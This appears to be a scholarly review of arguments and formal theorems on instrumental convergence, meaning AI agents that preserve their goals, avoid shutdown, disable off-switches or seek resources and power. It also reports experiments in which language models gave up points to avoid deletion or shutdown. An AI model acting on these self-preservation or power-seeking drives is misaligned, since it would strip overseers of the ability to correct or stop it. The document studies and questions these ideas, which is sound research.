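The reader seems right about Marian. On the first day she intends to paint the wall, believes she will finish only if she presses the button, and believes she will press it only if she now intends to. This violates the instrumental principle, whatever happens on the second day. But she could have avoided the violation by giving up on the wall, because an agent can satisfy the principle by dropping its end, as Ronya does on Monday night. The timing problem is therefore sound insofar as the principle forbids an agent to hold on to a goal while knowingly neglecting what it must do to keep it, but allows the agent to drop the goal.

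Expected-utility maximisation is less permissive. Another reader, Petr, considered two actions that each make ten paperclips, one of which also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that looks only one step ahead will be indifferent between them. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime will avoid the action that changes its goal, because it would stop making paperclips afterwards. Southan replied that it makes no difference how far ahead the agent looks, because an agent can foresee the whole future and still treat failing to achieve a goal as irrelevant if it will no longer have that goal by then.

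A third reader wrote out two quantities that an agent might maximise:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)] or E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here E is the expected value, the sum runs over all future times *t*, and sₜ is the state of the world at time *t*. V₀ represents the agent's present values, and Vₜ its values at time *t*. An agent that maximises the left-hand quantity judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to protect them. The reader pointed out that an agent that maximises the right-hand quantity would want to switch at once to goals that are very easy to satisfy, so it isn't indifferent to changes in its goals either. Southan's agent fits neither formula, because abandoning a goal is supposed to make things neither better nor worse for it. The reader knew of no satisfactory way to formalise such an agent.

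A maximiser in the ordinary sense uses the left-hand formula. If Ronya wants to minimise the number of times she refuses cake, she expects no refusals if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it, so she keeps it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* reports the general argument that a pure maximiser able to predict that an action would alter its utility function would never choose that action, but there are exceptions. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes it want to press the left again. The agent best achieves its original goal by pressing the left button, even though doing so changes that goal. Bostrom says an agent might also delete part of its goals if storing that part would use more resources than it was ever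 likely to be worth.

Gallow nevertheless finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards keeping them. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it cares only about which prize it gets, changing its desires makes no difference when it prefers *a* and leaves it worse off when it prefers *b*. The bias remains even if the agent may also care about the change itself, because keeping its desires lets it choose either prize, while changing them leads only to *a*. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its desires two times in three.

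This result is compatible with a modest version of the timing problem. Southan told readers that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and that the paper denies only that abandoning one is irrational. The paper's abstract goes further and rejects the claim that a rational agent will *tend* to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them. The lack of a rational requirement to preserve goals does not establish this stronger conclusion, since agents may tend to do things that rationality merely permits.

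Much of the remaining disagreement is about what it takes to have a goal. Seth Herd, a reader, argued that a goal without the workings of a desire is hardly a goal, and that the mechanisms that make a system pursue a goal would also stop it from deciding to give that goal up. Southan agreed that he needed to say more about this. Another reader expected AI systems to care about their goals as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and so to resist changes to them. The reader said that people are roughly like this, that current AI systems seem to be a little like it, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a different argument, which assumes that a superintelligence will not be wholly alien. This narrower argument may be enough for predicting what systems built by people will do.

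### What it takes to promote a goal

Premise 2 of the numbered argument is that a certain means would serve the agent's end. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the convergence thesis needs an account of what serving an end involves. He accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. He disputes the claim that trying to acquire extreme levels of physical resources would promote a superintelligent agent's goals almost whatever those goals were.

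The natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. But more likely than what? Sharadin considers three baselines, using an academic called Artie:

- **Doing nothing.** Artie will get a job at Princeton only by doing nothing further about the application. Doing nothing obviously promotes the goal, but it cannot be more likely to succeed than doing nothing.
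- **Not doing the action in question.** An email to the head of department would secure the job, and so would an email to the dean. If Artie would write to the dean instead, writing to the head of department makes success no likelier, so it does not count as promoting the goal even though it guarantees the job.
- **The probability beforehand.** Artie will probably publish regularly, which gives a 95% chance of tenure. Allowing for the small chances of publishing sporadically or not at all, the overall probability is about 91%. Sporadic publication gives a 75% chance, so it would count as working against tenure, although not publishing would give only a 0.1% chance.

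Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with one another. Doing A *rather than* B promotes a goal G if and only if

P(G | A) > P(G | B).

Reasons then become comparative too, so a statement about them can sound alarming but be harmless. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This is a cause for concern only if he is likely to face that choice.

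Sharadin treats resources the same way. Almost any agent has a reason to seek extreme resources rather than none, but this is dangerous only when those are the only options. He suggests that people could prevent such situations by guaranteeing every agent, artificial or human, a basic income. A reason to seek extreme rather than moderate resources would be much more dangerous, but many goals do not give an agent one. Someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as surely with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class has a reason to avoid extreme wealth.

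Goals like calculating the digits of pi look more threatening, because an agent could always use more resources for them. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown most possible goals are of this kind. Like Gallow, he also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He argues that trying to acquire extreme resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones and can fail in more ways, some disastrous.

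On the other account Sharadin considers, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world where 99% of the grains are counted fits it better than one where half are. Owning more resources does not improve the fit unless the goal itself involves owning them. Sharadin concludes that this account does not support the convergence thesis either.

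That conclusion does little to weaken the thesis, because the fit-based account, taken alone, would also exclude ordinary means. Looking up the shop's opening hours makes me more likely to get my gum, but it does not make the world resemble one in which I have bought it. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, which again raises the question of what to compare an action with.

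His comparative account is more useful, and it suits expected-utility maximisation, which compares all the available options. Anyone who predicts that an agent will take over the world's resources has to show that this is better for the agent than taking a moderate share. But his examples do not settle that comparison in every case. If the shop had raised its prices, the person with more than a dollar would be more likely to get the gum. For a maximiser with no other ends, even this tiny improvement is reason enough to get the extra money if doing so has no downside. The prediction then depends on the drawbacks and risks of pursuing more, which will vary with the agent's abilities.

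Sharadin says that his argument can be adapted to other dangerous behaviour, but it works less well against survival as a convergent goal. The coffee robot actually faces a choice between disabling its switch and walking past with it working, and in the earlier example disabling it raised the chance of delivery from 80% to 99%. Robots with many other errands would face a similar choice. They might still leave the switch alone because of the drawbacks of disabling it, but disabling it does promote their goals in Sharadin's sense.

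### Competing ends

Under all three standards, Thorstad can rationally decline to rob a bank because of the other things he cares about. If robbery were the only way to save his house, the instrumental principle would let him give up on saving it. The facilitative standard and expected-utility maximisation would both have him weigh the damage to his other ends against the money. If he valued the money at 40 points and the harm to other people and to the rule of law at −100, robbing the bank would score −60 and staying at home would score 0, so a perfect maximiser with these values would stay at home.

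So premise 4 of the numbered argument can still be true of him. By holding back, he would fail to take the means to his ends only if the money mattered more to him than everything the robbery would damage. A thief who saw a safe opportunity, judged it well worth taking and still did nothing might fail in this way.

An agent with competing ends may still behave badly. Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, and an agent with ordinary scruples might take a modest amount of power in ways that harm other people. But Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a much more extreme agent, one that would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to achieve its goals. Thorstad thinks most people do not seek world domination partly because they would fail and partly because they would not enjoy it. An AI system that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would have a flawed goal, but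 that flaw would not make it a threat to humanity.

He describes two kinds of flaw that could be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent counts some forms of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", gains on its other goals can add up to outweigh the badness of disempowerment. For example, an agent that counts disempowerment as a loss of a million points and each paperclip as a gain of one would accept the loss if it expected more than a million extra paperclips. Goals that an agent can never finish are especially prone to this, since there is always more to gain.

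Thorstad doubts that capable systems will have flaws this large. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, whether it would consider doing this. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to eradicate suffering and save lives. This is good evidence that the model could recognise a competing goal that its instructions had left out, but much weaker evidence that this goal would outweigh the assigned one if the model were running the trials.

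## How much rationality the formal results assume

Several researchers have tried to prove versions of the convergence thesis mathematically. They describe an agent and its situation, leave its goals open, and work out what it will do for most of the goals it might have. To derive behaviour from goals, they need a rule for how the agent chooses, which serves as premise 4. Most assume that the agent always chooses the best option. A few have found that much weaker rules lead to some of the same conclusions, which matters if real systems make mistakes.

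### Agents that always choose the best option

The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, each action moves it to another state with fixed probabilities, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

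Turner and colleagues establish what holds for "most" goals by shuffling a reward function, so that the same numbers go to different states, and comparing how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, going left might mean immediate death, while going right keeps thousands of possible futures open. If a reward function makes death the best final state, swapping death's reward with that of another final state makes survival better. There are many states to swap with, so most versions favour survival. The same reasoning applies to being switched off, if an agent that is off can never reach any other state. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will then avoid being switched off.

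Their definition of power also assumes optimal behaviour. A state's power is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. They point out that this gives odd results for agents with limited abilities. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery.

In one of their examples, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two end states, or right, where there are three. But two of the three each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10), a number with ten billion zeros. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find those two actions, so it has more power on the left. Two agents with the same goal may thus have reason to go in opposite directions if one is more competent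 than the other.

Even an optimal agent does not always move to the state with more power. In another example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the second action is optimal two times in three. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real agents usually cannot observe everything relevant to their task, but they expected their main conclusions to still hold.

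An earlier model, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), assumes equally strong rationality. It divides the universe into separate regions, and the agent "simply takes the best possible strategy" for allocating resources and acting across them. Extra resources can only add to the strategies available to the agent. If its utility does not depend on what happens in a region, it will therefore take resources from there whenever it gains more than it uses in taking them.

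### Random desires

Gallow's ideally rational agent is an expected-utility maximiser with randomly chosen desires. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than another to satisfy the agent, that its valuation of each world is as likely to fall above the average as below it by any given amount, and that its valuations of different worlds are independent. If such an agent faces a single choice between two actions, with no further choices to come, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. If a robot's only decision were whether to disable its off-switch, knowing that it was perfectly rational would not help predict its choice.

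When the agent has more than two actions available, its choice can be biased, but only to a limited degree. If it may care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself, each of *n* actions has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With three actions, that minimum is 25%.

Gallow also finds that the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, and averages are less often extreme, so an action with a certain outcome is more likely to be either the best or the worst available. He proves this for desires that follow a normal distribution. In his illustration, three actions that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. He does not think this supports Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement, for example, may leave more to chance, because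 the agent does not know what it will choose once its thinking has changed.

The agent is also biased towards actions that give it more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's, and there are ten prizes in all. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten. This bias can work against survival. In another of Gallow's games, the agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it lives. The bias makes it more likely to play.

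The value of waiting depends on how the agent will behave later. Gallow considers "resolute" agents, which choose the best overall plan and stick to it even if a later step no longer looks best, and "sophisticated" agents, which predict their own later choices and take them into account. Both are more likely to wait for a better prize because, unlike Professor Procrastinate, they can count on themselves to follow through.

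### Power in decision trees

Tarsney thinks that the theorems about reinforcement learning assume too much about an agent's goals and surroundings. He replaces the Markov decision process with any finite decision tree, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. His agent maximises expected utility and is certain that its values will stay the same and that it will keep maximising at every later choice. He assumes very little about those values: no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, no pattern of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

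In this model, a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Tarsney considers four definitions of "wider" and proves how often an agent with random values will choose the more powerful of two positions.

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries available in the other position, and some more | More likely than not |
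| A range that extends the other position's range in every direction | Practically certain |
| All the other position's lotteries and some more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| A range that extends the other's in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely than not |

Survival fits the first row, with some idealisation. A dead agent has only one lottery, the one that results from doing nothing, and a living agent can usually choose that one too. Free information also fits, at least in the weaker sense that it never takes a lottery away, since the agent can ignore what it learns. But Tarsney admits that real choices rarely if ever meet the first two definitions, because almost every action rules out some option.

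He also proves that when so little is known about agents' values, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict their choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other three. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one does better in A, where it is sure to avoid that outcome, than in B, where it has a 5/6 chance of avoiding it. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in B, where it has a 1/2 chance of getting it, than in A, where it has a 1/3 chance. Even if an agent is perfectly rational, we can't predict which position it will prefer without knowing something about how easily it is pleased.

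Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could be in a better position, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. So the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of dominating everyone else than for agents with many rivals, for whom a bid for power is risky and forecloses other things they may want. He adds that an agent might dislike seeking power, in which case its choice would not be certain even in the second row of the table.

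### Agents that choose badly

Some of these conclusions do not require optimality. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace it with a property they call retargetability. A decision rule with an adjustable input, such as a utility function, is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if rearranging the input can always turn a choice that favours A into one that favours B. If each input that favours A has *n* such rearrangements, all leading to different inputs, then at least *n* times as many inputs favour B as favour A.

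Their main illustration is a simplified Pac-Man with three final outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli work out what several decision rules would do under each assignment:

- **Maximising.** The agent picks the outcome with the highest utility, and survives under four of the six assignments.
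- **Minimising.** The agent picks the outcome with the *lowest* utility. It also survives under four of the six.
- **Noisy choice.** Under a rule called Boltzmann rationality, the agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(*u*/*T*), where *u* is the outcome's utility and *T* sets the amount of noise. With *T* = 1, it survives over 99% of the time under four assignments and less than 1% of the time under the two that make death best.
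- **Satisficing.** The agent picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those worth at least 3. It always survives under the two assignments that make death worthless, and survives half the time under the other four.

The result also covers any other rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Examples include agents that draw a few options at random and take the best of them, and "quantilizers", which choose at random from some top fraction of their options. Such rules treat the ghost differently from the cherry only because of their utilities, so each of the three outcomes comes up equally often when we average over all six assignments. Two of those outcomes involve survival, so all four agents in the list survive two times in three on average, including the one that always chooses the option it values least.

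Some rules fall outside the result. A "stubborn" agent that chooses death whatever its utilities are is not retargetable, and neither is an agent too weak to reach the other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player has to explore many rooms full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for playing video games, never learns to leave the first room, so none of the reward changes they consider will make it go elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better than DQN and is probably much more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will generally become more retargetable as they improve, since a good one can train an agent for many different tasks.

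The random agents in these results pick an outcome at random but then act competently to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it begins by climbing down a ladder, one of five available moves. An agent that picks its first move at random will die four times in five. But an agent that picks a random final screen and then does whatever gets it there will nearly always climb down, because very few of the possible final screens involve dying at the start.

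So the theorem does not require an agent to choose the outcome it values most, but applying the theorem to survival and power still requires the agent to reach whichever outcome it has chosen. An agent that picks an outcome at random can fully satisfy the instrumental principle by intending every step it believes necessary to reach that outcome, while falling far short of expected-utility maximisation. The argument therefore still assumes a version of premise 4, about how the agent carries out its plans.

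### One switch and four outcomes

A small example can separate the effect of rationality from the effect of one option leading to more outcomes. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. It assigns each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 100. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so an optimal robot stays on with probability 3/4.

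Now suppose the robot goes for its favourite outcome only with probability *r*, and otherwise flips a coin to decide whether to stay on. Its probability of staying on is

0.75*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.5 + 0.25*r*.

The figure is 70% at *r* = 0.8 and 55% at *r* = 0.2. These figures rise if the robot has more outcomes available when it is on, but only up to a limit. With 99 outcomes instead of three, an optimal robot would stay on 99% of the time, while a robot with *r* = 0.2 would stay on only about 60% of the time.

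For other decision rules, the overall tendency is a poor guide to how rational the robot is:

| How the robot chooses | Stays on overall | Stays on when being off is its favourite outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes for its favourite outcome | 75% | 0% |
| Goes for its favourite with *r* = 0.8, otherwise flips a coin | 70% | 10% |
| Picks one of the four outcomes at random | 75% | 75% |
| Always goes for the outcome it likes least | 75% | 100% |
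| Makes the best first choice, knowing it will pick at random afterwards | 50% | 0% |

An observer who knows how often robots stay on, but not what they value, cannot tell the optimal robot from the random one or from the one that always chooses its least preferred option. If researchers find that AI systems resist being switched off in most of the settings they test, the systems may be doing so as a means to their ends, but the finding alone does not establish this.

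The last row shows the opposite case, a robot that makes its first choice perfectly but knows that if it stays on, it will pick among the three outcomes at random. It therefore compares the value of being off with the *average* value of the other three, and either is equally likely to be higher. The robot has as many outcomes available as before, but it no longer tends to stay on, because extra options are worth less to an agent that can't rely on itself to choose well among them.

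### Goals learned in training

AI systems get their goals from training rather than from a random draw, so it is unclear whether these results apply to them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that a system learns a goal for which its behavior in training was optimal. Many goals may meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behavior equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

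Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down but cannot return to any state it met in training. Because training never involved the states it can now reach, swapping the rewards that a goal assigns to them doesn't affect how well the goal fits training. Suppose a goal makes shutting down the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces another goal that fits training equally well, but under which the agent stays on. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three states the figure is 3/4, as in the robot example, and with nine it is 90%.

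The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent cares enough about the future. It also counts the shutdown reward only once, while the agent can collect rewards in other states repeatedly, which favours staying on.

Krakovna and Kramar no longer assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from all possible goals, only from those that fit its training. They still assume that the trained agent pursues its goal perfectly, even in situations unlike any it has met. Their list of assumptions for others to investigate includes that the agent learns a goal at all, but not that it pursues that goal well. Yet an agent might be expected to make more mistakes in situations far from its training. The CoinRun agent remained competent when the coin moved, but the rest of the game still worked as it had in training.

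Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises other objections to this literature. Several of the theorems are about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, and showing that a system would disempower humanity takes a further argument. For example, the three outcomes open to the robot that stays on could be sweeping the floor, watering the plants and playing chess. He also objects that the theorems assume little about what developers will do, when we want to know how systems will behave given the choices developers actually make. And he describes a "wise fool problem", in which a system is clever enough to overpower humanity but the theorem models it as a simple reinforcement learner, with little capacity to understand or respond to reasons against doing so.

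His last complaint bears on premise 4. A richer model of an agent's thinking might make the agent better at pursuing a single goal, in which case greater rationality would strengthen the argument. But it might also let the agent recognise more of what it cares about and so find more reasons not to seize power, and greater rationality would then weaken the argument.

### Reliability over many steps

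Most of these models assume that only chance events in the world can stop an agent from carrying out its plan. Real systems also make mistakes. At the 95% reliability per step assumed earlier, an agent completes a 20-step plan only about 36% of the time.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing each step of a 20-step plan but can retry each failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The agent's chance of completing the plan is 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%. Without retries, it would need to get each step right 99.75% of the time to do as well. An agent that makes fairly frequent mistakes can therefore carry out long plans if it is good at correcting them.

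Retrying works only if the agent notices its mistakes. If it notices half of them, it completes the 20 steps about 59% of the time. Some steps also allow no second attempt, such as a robot disabling its off-switch before someone presses it. If one of the 20 steps is like this and the agent can retry the rest, its chance of success is about 91%.

Retrying also helps little when both attempts fail for the same reason. Carlsmith's electrical-grid system never considers plans that involve seeking power, so it would not consider them on a second attempt either. An agent that tries to disable its switch and fails through random error might succeed on a retry, although both kinds of failure could lower a measured success rate by the same amount.

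Reliability can also change which means are worth taking. Tarsney's exception is about near-absolute power, which would presumably take a long plan to acquire. Suppose having that power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that would succeed 36% of the time should make the attempt only if its prospects without it are worth less than 0.36. If the agent can correct its mistakes and so would succeed 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.95, and many more agents would find the attempt worthwhile. An agent that declines because it knows it would probably fail is not violating premise 4, since the means is not worth taking given its own goals and chance of success. Unreliability is much weaker protection against an agent disabling its off-switch, which might need only one or two steps.

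### Whether the danger lies in the plans

Some people who expect disaster from advanced AI think the details of how a system makes choices hardly matter. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, imagines picking a random plan from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Shorter plans are more likely to be picked. He thinks carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the task or the space of possible plans, not from the AI system's psychology.

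Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorems about optimal and retargetable agents, objects that this argument conflates two claims. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*, while what he calls success-conditioned convergence is the claim that most *plans* that achieve some difficult goal are dangerous. He argues that both claims need assumptions about AI psychology, by which he means anything that affects how a system works out what to do next.

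Turner's example is a hallway with one-way doors at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. If he has only a few minutes, the layout prevents him from eating both but does not determine which he eats. Similarly, the world determines how much less likely a system is to succeed if it sticks to safe plans, but not whether the system will accept that loss. The danger would lie wholly in the task only if there were no safe way to do it. Even random selection of plans, with shorter ones more likely, is an assumption about how a system chooses.

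One reader replied with an example from physics. An open sliding door connects two equal containers of gas. If you close the door, you will not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, and a good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. This is still a good explanation even though you could, in principle, track every particle and work the door quickly enough to let them through in only one direction. Likewise, the fact that an AI system could in principle favour safe plans does not show that the prevalence of dangerous ones is a bad explanation of what will happen. The reader was not sure the two cases are alike, and said only that Turner had not shown they are different.

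Turner seems right that the argument needs some assumption about how systems choose, and the reader seems right that a weak assumption might be enough. How weak it can be depends on how many dangerous plans would work for every safe one, and on how much less likely the system is to pick any given dangerous plan than a safe one. Suppose a million dangerous plans would work for every safe one. A system that was a thousand times less likely to pick each dangerous plan would still nearly always pick a dangerous one. If it was a billion times less likely, it would do so only about 0.1% of the time. Training can have a large influence on which plans a system considers and rejects, whereas people closing a door have almost no influence over which particles are on which side. Nobody has measured either number for a real system and a task of this difficulty.

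Bensinger's version of the argument also needs premise 4. He considers only plans that would succeed if carried out, so his claim covers only systems that find such a plan and follow it to the end. The proportion of successful plans that are dangerous does not show whether a system would be dangerous if it abandoned a plan partway through or never noticed a step needed to make the plan work.

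## Whether language models act for the outcomes they say they prefer

Premise 4 is that an agent reliably takes the means it believes would serve its ends. To test whether language models satisfy it, researchers have to identify which outcomes a model prefers and then check whether it acts to bring them about. They usually measure preferences by asking the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, and models answer consistently enough that their choices can be used to rank hundreds of outcomes. Since late 2025, several groups have tested whether models do anything to bring about the outcomes they rank highest.

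### From paired choices to a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, since the order can affect the choice, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

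To turn these frequencies into a ranking, they gave each outcome *o* an average utility μ(*o*) and a variance σ²(*o*), which allows for some wavering. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1.5, *y* has 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. Researchers find the averages and variances that best match the observed choices, then check whether the fitted utilities also predict choices left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred A to B,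 B to C and C to A.

A ranking inferred in this way is called an elicited preference. Its utilities have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them would not change any predicted choice. We can therefore tell that a model ranks one outcome below another, but not whether it would rather the lower one didn't happen.

It is also unclear how the models interpret the question. The prompt describes the options as observations about the state of the world, so one reader suggested that models may be judging them as pieces of news. Hearing that doctors have saved a Nigerian from malaria is good news. Hearing the same about an American is more worrying, because it raises the possibility of an outbreak in the United States. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but if the reader is right, this need not mean that it values American lives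 less. Mazeika replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world, and that the utilities had changed little when the team specified that the people would otherwise die. That answers part of the objection, but a model could still prefer one piece of news to another without intending to bring either about.

Other researchers have found the rankings less stable than they first appeared. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. Improving an outcome should never make a model less likely to choose it. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, met this standard in 54.1% of comparisons when it had to answer at once, and in 74.3% when it could first reason in writing. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere across the seven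 versions counts as a failure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences change with how the options are presented, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the setting in which a model is deployed changes which countries it favours.

### Valuing one outcome for the sake of another

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. They designed 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the better ending 70% of the time, for example, and the other only 20% of the time. If a model values a starting state *s* only for what it leads to, its value should be

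V(*s*) = Σ P(*e* | *s*) × R(*e*)

where the sum runs over the two endings *e*, and R(*e*) is how much the model values each. If the better ending is worth 100 and the worse one 0, the starting states should be worth 70 and 20. The researchers elicited utilities for all four states and measured how far they fell from the best-fitting values of this form.

The fit was closer in larger models. It disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the formula doesn't match just any four numbers. Larger models therefore seem to value starting states roughly according to where those states actually tend to lead.

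This is evidence that models recognise which states help bring about others, as premise 3 requires. It is only indirect evidence, because a model could have learned from human writing that people speak well of things that usually turn out well. It isn't evidence for premise 4, because the models took no steps towards any of these states. The coffee robot could rate "my off-switch is disabled" highly because that would help it fetch the coffee, and still go to fetch the coffee without disabling the switch.

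In another experiment the models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest elicited utility more than 60% of the time. The same reader objected that no paintings were in danger and that a model could surely tell. Mazeika replied that for language models "the things they say are effectively the things they do". That is fair when a situation calls only for an answer, as when someone asks for advice, but surviving or gaining resources and power usually takes more than an answer.

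### Giving up points to avoid shutdown

A slightly more demanding test is whether a model will give up one thing to get another. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. The researchers told the models to maximise their points, but added that choosing 3 would have a drawback, with a severity from 0 to 10. Depending on the version, the drawback was a period of shutdown, a chance of deletion, a period of human oversight, the loss of some capabilities or a cut in computing power. A sixth version had no drawback, but choosing 2 would earn the model free time. The researchers asked each question 50 times at each level.

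This gave 48 combinations of model and consequence. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 of them, and choices shifted substantially and in an orderly way as the stakes rose in only five. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the extra point once the chance of deletion reached about 50%. The earlier Claude Opus 4.1 gave it up at the slightest chance of deletion, but made the same choice no matter how long a shutdown it faced.

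Mikaelson and colleagues take the rarity of orderly trade-offs as evidence that current models lack unified preferences. This rarity is weaker evidence about instrumental rationality. The prompt assigned the goal of maximising points, and a model with that goal and no aversion to shutdown should choose 3 every time. It would show no trade-off, even though it would be taking the best means to its end.

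The models that did avoid the drawbacks might have been acting strategically. A model that is shut down or loses its abilities can't earn points in later rounds, so it might avoid shutdown to raise its total score. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the final round. A strategic player should care much less about shutdown, deletion and lost capabilities when no rounds remain.

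Most models did not behave this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points less often than before. GPT-4o became more tolerant of losing computing power, as the strategic explanation predicts, but less tolerant of oversight. It now gave up the extra point at a severity of about 4 instead of 7, although oversight would never have reduced its points.

The researchers found partial support for the strategic explanation in GPT-5, whose aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round. But they collected only ten answers at each level in that round, a fifth as many as before. The estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and with so few answers even an effect of −0.20 would have narrowly missed significance. The capability prompt also described its severity scale in terms of shutdown time, apparently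 by mistake.

The negative results are hard to interpret too. The original prompts never mentioned later rounds, so a model may have assumed from the start that there was only one. In that case, announcing the final round would not change even a perfectly strategic player's behavior. A model might also want to avoid deletion for the sake of something outside the game. The experiment is evidence against the idea that these models were protecting future points, but it doesn't show whether they treat survival as a means to anything else.

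### Advice and work for favoured causes

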